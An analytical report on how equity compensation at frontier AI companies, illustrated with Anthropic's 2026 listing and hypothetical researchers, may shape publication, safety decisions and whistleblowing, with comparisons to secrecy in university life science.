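# Equity pay, openness and safety norms in frontier AI research

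## How frontier AI researchers are paid, and which norms are at stake

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones in the United States and Britain are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for a small pool of researchers, who receive a salary and, if they are senior, a much larger amount in equity. Equity means shares in the employer, or rights to shares, so its worth rises and falls with the company's value. At the companies that have grown fastest in value, early employees now hold stakes worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars.

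The same researchers do work that affects people outside the company. They choose which results to write up, they test models for dangerous behaviour, and they may be among the few who know that a test went badly. Critics worry that researchers whose wealth depends on the company's valuation will publish less, look less hard for hazards and keep quiet about any they find. Defenders of equity answer that it gives staff a reason to care whether the company survives its own mistakes, and that a rich employee can afford to quit. Both sides are making causal claims, and testing them requires knowing how the pay works.

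### From grant to sale

Equity pay mostly takes two forms, stock options and restricted stock. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which companies usually set at the share's value on the day of the grant. The holder can buy at that price and keep the difference if the share rises, or let the option lapse and lose nothing if the share falls below it. With restricted stock, the company promises shares, often as restricted stock units (RSUs), and delivers them once the employee has met certain conditions. Because the employee doesn't have to buy the shares, an RSU keeps some value after a fall in the share price that would leave an option worthless.

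Employees do not own either form of equity on the first day. It vests, or becomes theirs, over time, commonly in monthly or quarterly steps across four years. Employees who leave normally lose whatever has not vested. Many grants start with a cliff, a period in which nothing vests, which traditionally lasts a year. Competition for staff has shortened the cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in 2025 and then, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported that December, abolished it.

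A hypothetical researcher joined Anthropic on 1 January 2024 with options on 480,000 shares at an exercise price of $2.91 each, vesting over four years with a one-year cliff. Only the price is real; it is the average for the company's outstanding options, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

If she had resigned in December 2024, she would have left with no equity. On 1 January 2025 a quarter of the grant, 120,000 options, vested, and another 10,000 vested every month after that. She could now exercise them, but she needed about $350,000 in cash to buy the shares, and possibly more for tax. She also had no market to sell the shares in. Employees of a private company generally need its consent to sell their shares.

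Private companies ease this with tender offers, organised events in which staff may sell some of their shares. Anthropic was planning one in February 2026 at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Outside investors were to spend $5 billion to $6 billion, and current and former employees with at least a year's service could sell, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* (2026). Suppose our researcher, who had 250,000 vested options by then, kept them all.

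Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, her 340,000 vested options were worth $27.2 million after the cost of exercise, and her 140,000 unvested options were worth $11.2 million. She still could not sell most of them. Insiders usually sign a lock-up before a listing, promising not to sell for a set period so that they do not flood the market. Anthropic's lock-up let non-founder staff, former staff and consultants sell 10% of their holdings on the first trading day. If she sold 34,000 shares, a tenth of what had vested, at that day's closing price of $97.17, she cleared about $3.2 million before tax.

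The remaining shares unlock in stages. Employees may sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, and the founders may sell 29% of their shares about 180 days after the debut, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). More shares unlock after each set of quarterly results until all are unlocked, according to Michael Kramer in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

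Waiting to sell is risky. Anthropic's stock first traded publicly at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 five days later. By 4 December, it was about 45% above the offer price, *Fortune* reported. Our researcher would have lost nearly $7 million on her remaining 446,000 options between the first day's close and 24 November, then gained roughly $17 million over the next ten days. Employees of the AI chip maker Cerebras who held on to their shares did worse, as the shares fell sharply in the six months after its listing, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

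If she had resigned on the day of the listing, she would have given up $11.2 million. Each month she stayed, about $800,000 worth of options vested. Her options no longer gave her much of the protection against loss that options usually provide, because with an exercise price of $2.91 it would only matter if the company nearly collapsed. If the share price fell from $83 to $40, she would lose $43 per option, the same as a shareholder would lose per share. A colleague hired just before the listing, with an exercise price near $83, would have much to gain from a rise and no exercise value to lose in a fall.

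### What the Anthropic listing was worth to staff

The offering covered 980 million shares. Anthropic sold about 956 million of them and raised roughly $79.4 billion. Each of the seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million and kept about 237 million shares. For Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the sale was around 1.4% of what he owned.

Money and votes are largely separate at Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public filing for the sale, describes a single share that gives the founders jointly 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Other employees receive a special class of stock that carries votes on only a few matters and has no economic value. Their wealth is in ordinary shares and awards, which give them little control.

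Most press reports, including Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, put the wealth of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or $44 million each. Four days later, Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*, gave a figure of about $433 billion. The two figures can be reconciled using the share counts in the prospectus, the document a company must give to investors.

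| | Shares (millions) | At the $83 offer price | At the $97.17 first-day close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding options | 1,774 | $147.3bn | $172.4bn |
| Unvested restricted stock units | 1,027 | $85.2bn | $99.8bn |
| Seven co-founders' shares, about 237 million each | 1,659 | $137.7bn | $161.2bn |
| Total | 4,460 | $370.2bn | $433.4bn |

The first two rows add up to $232.5 billion at $83 a share, and all three rows add up to $433 billion at $97.17. The founders' shares account for about $138 billion of the $201 billion difference, and the first-day rise in price accounts for about $63 billion.

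So the smaller figure leaves out the founders' main holdings, but it may not leave the founders out altogether. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, described parity among them "down to the last stock option", and any options they hold could be among the 1,774 million.

The $232 billion is before tax and before the $5.2 billion that holders would have to pay to exercise their options, so staff could not take all of it home in cash. More than a third of it consists of restricted stock units that employees had still to earn by staying. The figure also omits shares that employees already own outright, which makes it too low as a measure of their holdings. The lock-up terms allow a rough estimate of how many such shares there are. Up to 315 million shares could be sold on the first day under the 10% rule, which implies a base of about 3.15 billion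 shares, some 350 million more than all the options and stock units combined. Former staff and consultants hold part of that base, which is another reason not to divide the total by the current headcount.

A bigger problem with the average is that hardly anybody is near it. Hill, a firm that invests in private companies, modelled the distribution and estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, as Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Fore reported that Hill put 598 people other than the founders at $100 million or more, while CNBC reported only that there were 400 or more. If Hill is about right, those 598 hold at least $60 billion, over a quarter of the pool. Some 2,500 employees hold less than $10 million each, which puts the median at around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

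Ten million dollars is still a lot of money to have tied to one share price. But "the $44 million researcher" may not exist, and none of these estimates separates researchers from salespeople, lawyers or recruiters. Hill's figures also come from a model, without access to payroll data.

### Stakes at the other companies

OpenAI is the nearest comparison, since it also works almost entirely on AI. It filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had delayed the plan, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Because OpenAI is still private, its staff depend on tender offers to sell their shares, and in October 2025 they sold $6.6 billion worth at a company valuation of $500 billion. *The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's stock-based pay for 2025 at an average of about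 $1.5 million per employee. That figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's $44 million, because it measures the cost of one year's awards, while Anthropic's measures the value of several years' awards after an enormous rise in the share price.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta receive stock in companies that earn most of their money from advertising. Alphabet, Google's parent, does not separately report how much stock DeepMind's staff hold. The best-known figures for Meta are for individual recruits. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million in cash and stock over four years. Only a few people received such offers, so they are a poor guide to ordinary pay at Meta.

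xAI has moved from one group to the other. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, took it over in February 2026 in an exchange of shares that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX then listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. A researcher at xAI now owns a piece of a launch business and a satellite internet network along with the AI.

Suppose a safety problem delays a model and takes 10% off the value of a company's AI business, and a researcher there holds $10 million in stock. She loses $1 million if the company does only AI, but $200,000 if AI makes up a fifth of its value. Stock in a listed company is also easy to sell as it vests, so a researcher at Google who dislikes the exposure can get rid of most of it, while one at OpenAI has to wait for the next tender offer.

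Diversification weakens the tie to the share price but doesn't affect vesting. Someone with a four-year package at Meta who leaves early loses the unvested part, however much Meta earns from advertising. Diversification also doesn't remove the tie completely, since investors now value Alphabet and Meta partly on their prospects in AI.

### Norms of science, and three things to measure

Concerns about money in research depend on some idea of how researchers should behave. In a classic 1942 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton named four norms of science. Findings belong to the whole community, so scientists should not keep them secret (he called this "communism"; later writers prefer "communalism"). Scientists should judge claims by impersonal standards, whoever makes them (universalism). Scientific institutions should restrain self-interest, chiefly by exposing work to the scrutiny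 of rivals (disinterestedness). And nobody should accept a claim before testing it (organised scepticism). In 1974 Ian Mitroff published interviews with 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, and found that they also followed the opposite of each norm. They kept secrets, judged work by its author, pursued their own interests and held on to theories against the evidence. Many defended this conduct as useful to science, arguing, for example, that secrecy let a scientist check a result before a rival could rush to publish it. For a 2007 paper, Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond de Vries surveyed 3,247 American scientists. Most endorsed Merton's norms, admitted that their own conduct fell somewhat short, and thought their colleagues behaved much worse.

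University scientists who own no shares also hoard data and guard their claims to being first, so secrecy at an AI company is not in itself a sign that equity is affecting researchers' behavior. Detecting an effect of equity means looking for departures from what researchers would do without it, which might appear in three kinds of conduct.

Publication and sharing covers which methods, data, code, models and safety findings an organisation releases to outsiders, how soon, and in how much detail. Counting papers is a poor measure of this, because a company can publish steadily and still leave out what rivals or critics would most like to know.

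Safety decisions are choices about whether to investigate a hazard, whether to report it, and whether to let it delay or stop a project. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described a typical case to NPR, in which a company with an advanced model ready must decide whether to hold it back for a couple of months of extra tests. Senior staff make most of these decisions and tend to have the largest equity stakes.

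Speaking up means raising a concern with a manager, a regulator or the public. Whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, is the form employers most often resist. Contracts as well as incentives can affect whether people speak up. OpenAI, for example, made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing their vested equity.

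### The causal question

Both scholars NPR consulted about Anthropic's staff expected the money to matter. Tallarita argued that if employees make safety decisions that are bad for business, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thought that so many new multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in a system's safety.

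Tallarita's mechanism, though, works through outside investors, so it would operate just as well in a company that paid every researcher in cash. A test of equity pay has to exclude it, along with much else, by comparing the company with a hypothetical version of itself that faces the same competition but pays the same people the same value in cash.

The phrase "the same people" excludes selection effects. A company that offers large stakes may attract and keep the people who care most about money, and may differ from its rivals for that reason alone. Anthropic seems aware of this risk. According to Fore, in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, it asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero.

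Holding the company and its competition fixed separates the effect of equity pay from other motives for secrecy and haste. Even if nobody at Anthropic owned a share, its managers would have reason to hide a training method from OpenAI, withhold a result that could help someone build a weapon, or protect model files from theft.

Theifying condition "the same value" accounts for wealth, but the value has to be measured on a specific date. Our invented researcher's options had no exercise value on the day she got them and were worth $38 million by the listing. Comparing them with a cash payment equal to their modest worth in 2024 mixes the effect of owning shares with the effect of having become rich. It is more precise to use the value on the day of the decision and compare $38 million in options with $38 million in cash. This comparison is useful only for isolating a cause, because a company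 could not actually pay on those terms. Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter was about $17 billion, so paying $232 billion would take more than three years of revenue at that rate.

Finally, cash, unlike equity, has a value that does not depend on the company's valuation, and an employer can pay it with or without conditions. A bonus payable in 2028 only to those still employed would give researchers as strong a reason to stay as unvested stock, but little reason to care about the share price. Any effect of equity could therefore come from its price, the threat of forfeiture, or both, and a remedy for one may not address the other. No frontier AI company has randomly assigned cash or equity to its researchers, so the evidence has to come from comparisons that hold some of these conditions fixed while others vary.

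## How an equity stake can change what a researcher does

Equity could affect a researcher's conduct in five ways. The share price and the threat of forfeiture directly affect her wealth. The other three ways are less direct. A stake can bias how she reads evidence, colleagues who hold stakes can put pressure on her, and the offer of equity can change who works at the company.

| Channel | Input | Effect | Where it fails |
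|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | The shares she holds or expects to receive | Bad news costs her money, so she delays it or softens it | The news would not move the price, or silence would lead to a bigger fall |
| Forfeiture | Unvested equity and a risk of losing the job | She avoids conflict with her employer until more has vested | Little remains unvested, or the law or anonymity protects her job |
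| Motivated reasoning | A large stake and ambiguous evidence | She sincerely judges a risk to be smaller than it is | The evidence is clear, or someone without a stake checks it |
| Social pressure | Her colleagues' stakes | She keeps quiet to spare them, or to avoid their blame | Colleagues share her worry, or cannot tell who spoke |
| Selection | The pay on offer to candidates and staff | Optimists and people drawn by money join, and worried people leave | Rivals pay the same way, or people join for other reasons |

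Only the share-price effect is specific to equity. A researcher can also forfeit deferred cash, and a cash bonus for the whole team would also give her colleagues a reason to want her to stay silent.

### What speaking up costs her

Another hypothetical researcher has $24 million in vested shares (V) and $16 million in unvested shares (U). Her $40 million total is close to the $44 million average that Fore reported for Anthropic, which is far more than the typical employee there holds. She has found a hazard in a model and is deciding whether to tell a regulator or the press.

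Suppose that her disclosure lowers the share price by a fraction d, and that the company dismisses her with probability q. If she keeps her job, her whole stake loses the fraction d. If the company dismisses her, she loses that fraction of her vested shares and all of her unvested ones. Her expected loss is therefore:

L = dV + [q + (1 − q)d]U

A plausible value for d is 2.8%, the average fall researchers have measured in the five days after employees publicly accused companies of financial misconduct. With no risk of dismissal, L is $1.12 million. With a 30% risk, the loss on the vested shares is still $0.67 million, but the expected loss on the unvested shares rises from $0.45 million to $5.11 million, which brings L to about $5.8 million.

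Once the risk of dismissal passes about 7%, the researcher's expected loss from forfeiting her unvested shares exceeds her loss from the fall in share price. At a 30% risk, the price would have to fall by nearly 11% for the two losses to be equal.

She also has a reason to wait. If the $16 million vests evenly over two years, waiting six months moves $4 million from U to V and cuts her expected loss from $5.8 million to $4.6 million. Vesting may therefore delay a report without suppressing it permanently, though a six-month delay could easily last until after the model's launch.

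Employers want equity to make leaving expensive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) reports that companies granted more options to rank-and-file staff after American courts rejected a doctrine that had let them stop former employees from joining rivals where they would inevitably reveal trade secrets. This was especially true of companies with rivals nearby. Anthropic and OpenAI also have rivals nearby, since both are based in San Francisco.

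Paul Oyer, an economist at Stanford, argued in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* that options help firms keep staff without renegotiating pay, because options tend to gain value when the whole industry is booming, which is also when competing employers offer more. This means that a researcher with a safety concern would lose the most by being dismissed during a boom, when companies are also most eager to launch products.

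*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, names the loss of equity as a form of retaliation that keeps employees from reporting dangerous activities to the US government. Resigning costs more, because the employee is then certain to lose her unvested shares. If our researcher quit and went public, she would lose about $16.7 million. Some people accept such a loss. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety two months before any of his equity there would have vested.

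Legal protection is meant to lower q, the risk of dismissal. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that shielding whistleblowers from retaliation could make them significantly more likely to report. If protection cut our researcher's q from 30% to 10%, her expected loss would fall to $2.7 million.

### When speaking up pays

Equity also gives her a reason to speak. Let p be the probability that the hazard would otherwise cause a failure that halves the share price, and that her disclosure prevents it. Silence then exposes her to an expected loss of p × $20 million. If she runs no risk of dismissal, disclosure pays when p exceeds 5.6%, or about one chance in eighteen. If the risk of dismissal is 30%, p has to exceed about 29%. (Counting the averted loss only on the shares she expects to keep gives 33%, but that method charges her the full price of forfeited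 shares that the failure would have halved anyway.)

This simple calculation treats the fall in price as immediate and lasting, ignores tax, treats options as shares and gives every dollar she loses the same weight. It also assumes that nobody else would reveal the hazard. If the news would leak anyway, her speaking would not cause the loss from the fall in price. Finally, it assumes that her vested shares are safe, which was not true for OpenAI staff when the company's exit terms threatened vested equity. If dismissal put her whole $40 million at risk, L would be $12.8 million at q = 30%.

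Even so, the sum reflects the best argument for equity, that it makes employees care about failures that would ruin the company later. If a badly tested model causes a scandal two years after an employee leaves, she loses a great deal if she has kept shares but little if she earned only a salary. Keeping shares therefore gives her a reason to welcome a delay that prevents the scandal.

A company can have a commercial interest in safety, and equity would give its staff a share in that interest. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that supplies a group of competing businesses. Accidents are costly in the model, so profit can motivate both the provider and its customers to spend money on preventing them. The analysis covers lower-impact errors of the sort that more data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

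### Harm that never reaches the share price

The researcher's calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. If a failure would halve the share price, she loses $20 million whether the public suffers $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion. If a failure would harm outsiders without affecting the share price, preventing it earns her nothing, and she still bears the cost of disclosure.

Such cases may be common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the harms fall on third parties. One of its examples is sexual imagery made of people without their consent, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm. A shareholder also cannot lose more than her shares are worth, so if a disaster is large enough to destroy the company, any further damage costs her nothing.

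Law can close part of the gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, names regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency rules as instruments that could do this. A shareholder would then have more reason to prevent harm, because harm would lower the price of her shares.

Liability may still be too weak a deterrent. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), many AI companies probably see falling behind competitors as a more pressing threat to their survival than rare and uncertain liability. A researcher who wants her company to last for decades might therefore push for an earlier launch. Her own horizon may also be short, because if she sells her shares in 2027, a hazard that comes to light in 2030 won't reduce what she made from them.

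### What equity adds to an ordinary job

Any employee who reports a hazard risks her salary and her career. Fore found Anthropic advertising base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers. At the midpoint of $600,000, a 30% chance of dismissal followed by a year without work costs an expected $180,000. If dismissal instead damaged her career so that she earned $300,000 a year less for ten years, the same 30% chance would cost an expected $900,000. Either loss could frighten someone without savings, but both are much smaller than the $5.8 million our researcher stands to lose on her equity.

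To find how much of the $5.8 million is due to equity as such, compare four ways of holding the same $40 million.

| How she holds the $40 million | Expected loss if q = 0 | Expected loss if q = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $24m in vested and $16m in unvested shares | $1.12m | $5.79m |
| $24m in cash and $16m in cash payable only if she stays | $0 | $4.80m |
| All in vested shares | $1.12m | $1.12m |
| All in cash already paid | $0 | $0 |

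At a 30% risk of dismissal, more than four-fifths of the loss comes from the condition that she must stay, and that part would remain if the company paid her in deferred cash. Deferred cash might even be worse for safety, because she could lose it for speaking but would have no financial reason to prevent a failure unless it would bankrupt the company. Vested shares balance these incentives better, since above the 5.6% threshold she gains financially from disclosure however likely the company is to dismiss her.

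Selling shares makes her more independent of the company. If she had sold her vested shares, she would have $24 million before tax, which she would keep even if she were dismissed or the share price fell. Speaking up at a 30% risk of losing her unvested shares would still mean an average loss of $5.1 million, but she could bear that far more easily than a colleague with a mortgage and no savings. If all her shares had vested and she had sold them, only her salary and career would remain at risk. She would also no longer have shares giving her a financial reason to protect the company from failure, so her independence would do the most good if she cared about the hazard for its own sake.

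### How far one employee can move the price

Economists have long doubted that shares affect how ordinary employees behave, because one person's work hardly changes the value of a large company. In an example from Stanford's Graduate School of Business (Stanford GSB, 2001), a new graduate at a multibillion-dollar company creates $1 million of value for shareholders and gets back less than a dollar through his options. If our researcher held a $40 million stake in a company worth $1.76 trillion and added $1 million to its value, her shares would gain only about $23. The $1.76 trillion is the value that Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, gave for Anthropic after its first day of trading.

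Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, tested whether incentives explain option grants to middle managers. For each company, they compared the extra pay staff would need to accept the risk of options with the extra effort the options could plausibly induce. For many companies, the cost of the risk was several orders of magnitude larger than the value employees placed on that effort. They rejected incentives as the explanation for broad option plans and concluded that companies mainly use these plans to attract optimists and keep staff.

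They allowed that options can still work as incentives if an employee can take an action that greatly affects the company's value, requires very little effort from her, and is extremely hard for the company to observe. Keeping quiet about a dangerous test result can meet all three conditions, and so can a quick, unrequested check of a suspicious result. Chen (2025), in *Employee Stock Options*, a review for the Swedish Agency for Growth Policy Analysis, makes a related point about work in which one person's failure ruins the whole product, as when a worker on an aircraft assembly line is careless.

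The standard doubt therefore applies to a researcher's daily effort, and much less to the rare decision that could stop a launch. At companies with broad plans in Oyer and Schaefer's main sample, the average annual grant to non-executives was also much smaller, at about $37,000, or roughly a thousandth of our researcher's stake.

### Why options can reward a gamble

Most of the analysis so far would apply to options as well as shares, but an option can make a risky decision more attractive. Suppose the share price is $80, and rushing a model to market would send it to $120 or $30 with equal probability. The average outcome is $75, so a shareholder would lose $5 a share on average. A colleague whose options have an exercise price of $80 and are about to expire would gain either $40 per option or nothing, an average of $20. If the share price stayed at $80, her options would be worth nothing.

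An option with Anthropic's average exercise price of $2.91 would lose the same $5 as a share. Few of the company's options can have an exercise price near the market price. Exercising all of them would cost $5.2 billion, which is enough to exercise at most 63 million options at $83 each, or under 4% of the total. The incentive to gamble is therefore likely to be weak among Anthropic's early staff and stronger among people anywhere in the industry who received options with an exercise price near the current share price.

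Evidence from other industries suggests that stock options affect risk-taking. Chen describes research by Chang and colleagues on 1,394 American high-tech companies between 1998 and 2003, in which employee options led to more patents and more citations to them. The effect was stronger where the options gained more from volatility in the share price than where they gained more from a rise in it. Chen treats this as a benefit, since research needs people who will try things that may fail. But a company cannot easily limit this risk-taking to experiments, and patents do not measure whether staff also took more risks with safety. An equity stake can also discourage risk-taking, because a researcher with most of her wealth in one company may want it to avoid gambles altogether.

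### Judging a risk with money at stake

Unlike the researcher in our example, a real one has to estimate p from test results that colleagues may interpret differently, and her estimate can determine whether she discloses. At a 30% risk of dismissal, she expects to gain by disclosing if she estimates p at 35% and to lose if she estimates it at 20%. Her estimate may be skewed by motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants while believing that one is weighing the evidence fairly. A rule against lying would not stop this, because motivated reasoning doesn't require a decision to deceive.

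Internal auditors, who check and report on their employer's controls, are in a similar position to researchers who test their employer's models. *Incentives for dishonesty* (Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues, 2017) cites work by Omar and Stewart which found that pay tied to company performance significantly affected auditors' objectivity when bias could help the company meet its targets. Pay tied to individual performance had no such effect, apparently because auditors worried about their jobs and long-term careers. This supports the idea that a stake in the whole company can distort professional judgement, though it does not show whether the auditors knew they were biased.

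Employees may also overestimate what they stand to lose. Chen cites a survey in which 77 mid-level managers and 111 people about to enter management valued their options more highly than a standard pricing formula does. If our researcher expects the shares to double, she may think of her $16 million in unvested shares as $32 million, so forfeiting them would seem a bigger loss.

### Colleagues with something to lose

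If a researcher's disclosure lowered the share price by 2.8%, the $232 billion of options and stock units at Anthropic would lose about $6.5 billion in value, or $1.2 million per employee on average. Her teammates would know this, and some might be waiting to sell shares to buy a house.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers why employees might hold back when an outside reviewer asks whether their company is following its own safety rules. They may fear retaliation from colleagues or managers, or want to keep their high pay. The paper suggests that a group may also develop a "code of silence", and that the release of a model or a rise in the company's market value could act as a collective reward for keeping to it. An employee who spoke up could then cost colleagues money as well.

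Their evidence for collective rewards is an experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues, who recruited 95 internal auditors at two conferences in Germany in 2016. Each auditor had three minutes to find ten mistakes in a list of thirty sums, then marked another participant's answers using the correct solutions. In one round, two partners shared the money for their combined score, so each could raise both partners' pay by marking too generously.

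When these marks determined pay, the auditors overstated their partners' scores by 16.4% on average. Of their reports, 30% were untruthful, compared with 14% when a false report earned the marker nothing. When the experimenters checked the scores, average scores in the team round were not significantly inflated. The published version, *Incentives for Dishonesty* (Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues, 2020), reports that students behaved in much the same way.

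Shared pay thus led some professionals to lie knowingly, even for a few euros, although 70% still told the truth. Two reasons for the lying may also apply in a company. According to HWR Berlin (2024), summarising research by Tim Lohse and Sven Simon, people in a group feel less personally responsible for a dishonest act and can tell themselves that they did it for the others. But the auditors' lies hurt nobody they could see, and each one directly raised the liar's pay, whereas a researcher who hides a hazard may endanger strangers and may not affect the share price.

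Colleagues' stakes can also help safety. Chen reports that option plans raised profitability more in small companies than in large ones, perhaps because colleagues there can watch and correct one another. Teammates who fear that a careless test will sink the company have reason to insist on a better one. But they would usually rather fix a problem quietly than warn the public. If our researcher told only her manager, the share price would not move, and a 5% risk of dismissal would give her an expected loss of $0.8 million. She would then gain on average from reporting internally if p exceeded 4%. Shared ownership may therefore encourage staff to fix hazards but discourage them from telling outsiders.

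### Who joins and who stays

Oyer and Schaefer calculated that a somewhat risk-averse employee who expected the shares to rise by about 25% a year would prefer a typical package of salary and options to a cash salary that cost the company the same. Someone who expected less might take a cash salary elsewhere. Chen also describes an experiment by Hales and colleagues in which more optimistic people were more likely to choose pay linked to a share price, even after the researchers controlled for risk tolerance.

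People who are optimistic about a company's shares may also be optimistic about the safety of its models, since someone who expects a serious accident has less reason to want the shares. If a person with that worry joins anyway and later leaves because of it, the remaining staff will be less worried on average than before.

Anthropic's early history suggests the opposite. Nolan reports that most of its first employees came from the AI safety community and joined when nobody could count on the shares becoming valuable. Nolan's sources, including three former employees, said the company had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The large gains may have attracted people with other priorities, but any company that hires thousands of people in five years will find it hard to preserve its founders' outlook, however it pays its staff.

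Not every candidate remembers Anthropic's interview question about the stock falling to zero. Mills (2026), in an earlier *Scoop*, reports that some recall a more general one about safety decisions that would reduce revenue. Two former employees said the question was not always asked. It is a weak filter, since candidates can guess the answer the interviewer wants, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching.

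The kind of researcher a company attracts is also hard to attribute to that company's equity. OpenAI, Google and Meta offer stock too, so a researcher who mainly wants to get rich has several choices, and equity does little to sort people among them. It probably has more effect on whether researchers choose industry over universities and government institutes, which cannot offer shares.

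## Publication delay and data withholding in university life science

Universities cannot pay their scientists in shares, but since about 1980 many American biologists have gained a financial interest in their own results in other ways. Some patent their discoveries, some take research money from companies, and a few own part of a company that sells products based on their laboratory's discoveries. For decades, researchers have been able to compare these scientists with colleagues in the same departments who have none of these ties, but they have hardly ever studied share ownership by itself.

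### Patents, sponsors and start-ups

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let American universities own inventions their staff made with federal research money and license them to companies. Universities usually share the licensing fees with the inventors. Also in 1980, the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium, which opened much more of biology to patenting. American universities obtained 434 patents in 1983 and 3,259 in 2003, according to *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* (Cohen and Walsh, 2008). Their licensing income rose from about $200 million in 1991 to $1.3 billion in 2003.

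Companies formed closer ties with universities over the same period. *The Triple Helix* (Campbell, Koski and Blumenthal, 2004) describes a 1994 survey in which 88% of life science companies employed academics as consultants and 59% paid for university research. Only 7% said that faculty members were significant shareholders. Start-ups short of cash sometimes paid academic advisers in stock, and scientists who helped found a company could receive much more.

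Each of these ties should affect openness differently. In most countries, an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent loses the right to one. A scientist who wants a patent therefore has a reason to delay a paper, but only until she files. A sponsor can end a grant, and its contract commonly gives it 30 to 90 days to review a paper before submission. Shares give a scientist a longer-lasting reason to withhold results, because keeping rivals behind may help the company for as long as she owns part of it.

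### What scientists admitted to

Much of the American evidence comes from surveys of life scientists by David Blumenthal, Eric Campbell and their colleagues. In 1994 and 1995, Blumenthal, Campbell and Causino surveyed faculty at the 50 universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Of the 2,052 who replied, 28% had research support from companies. Among those with this support, 14.5% said their work had led to trade secrets, compared with 4.7% of the rest, and 35% said they had considered commercial prospects when choosing topics, compared with 14%.

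Blumenthal, Gluck and Louis found the same pattern among biotechnology faculty in the 1980s, but warned that it did not prove company money was the cause. Scientists whose work has obvious commercial value attract sponsors and also have more worth keeping secret.

Blumenthal and colleagues (1997) studied publication delay using 2,167 replies, probably to the same mailing. In the previous three years, 19.8% of these scientists had at least one paper delayed by more than six months. Qualifying reasons included applying for a patent, negotiating over one, settling who owned an invention, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of unwelcome results. Separately, 8.9% had refused to share results with another university scientist.

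Publication delay was much more strongly associated with commercialising one's own research (odds ratio 3.15) than with having a research relationship with a company (odds ratio 1.34). If 15% of scientists with neither tie had a paper delayed, those ratios would imply delays for about 36% of scientists commercialising their work and 19% of those with a company research relationship.

That gap could mean that scientists respond more to personal gain than to company funding. But part of it is nearly automatic, because people who commercialise research often apply for patents, and the survey counted patent applications as a reason for delay. The figures on refusals avoid this problem. Commercially active scientists were also more likely to refuse when a colleague asked for results (odds ratio 2.45). Still, "commercialisation" is too broad a category to show whether shares, patents or licensing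 income mattered.

Campbell led another survey in 2000, focused on genetics, which 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at 100 universities answered, according to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). Of the geneticists who had asked another academic for information, data or materials behind a published finding, 47% had been refused at least once in three years. But only 12% of geneticists admitted refusing such a request themselves.

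The 47% makes withholding sound more common than it was. Cohen and Walsh note that academics turned down only about 10% of the geneticists' requests. Someone who makes eight requests, each with a 10% chance of refusal, has a 57% chance of being turned down at least once. The refusals still did damage, as 28% of geneticists had difficulty replicating published results and 24% said their own publications were significantly delayed.

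Campbell's team also asked why scientists refused. *The Genetic Data Market* (Spector-Bagdady, 2025) gives the most common reasons. Of those who had withheld something, 80% said that producing it took too much effort, 64% wanted to protect a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% wanted to protect their own. A professor with no commercial interests could have given any of these reasons.

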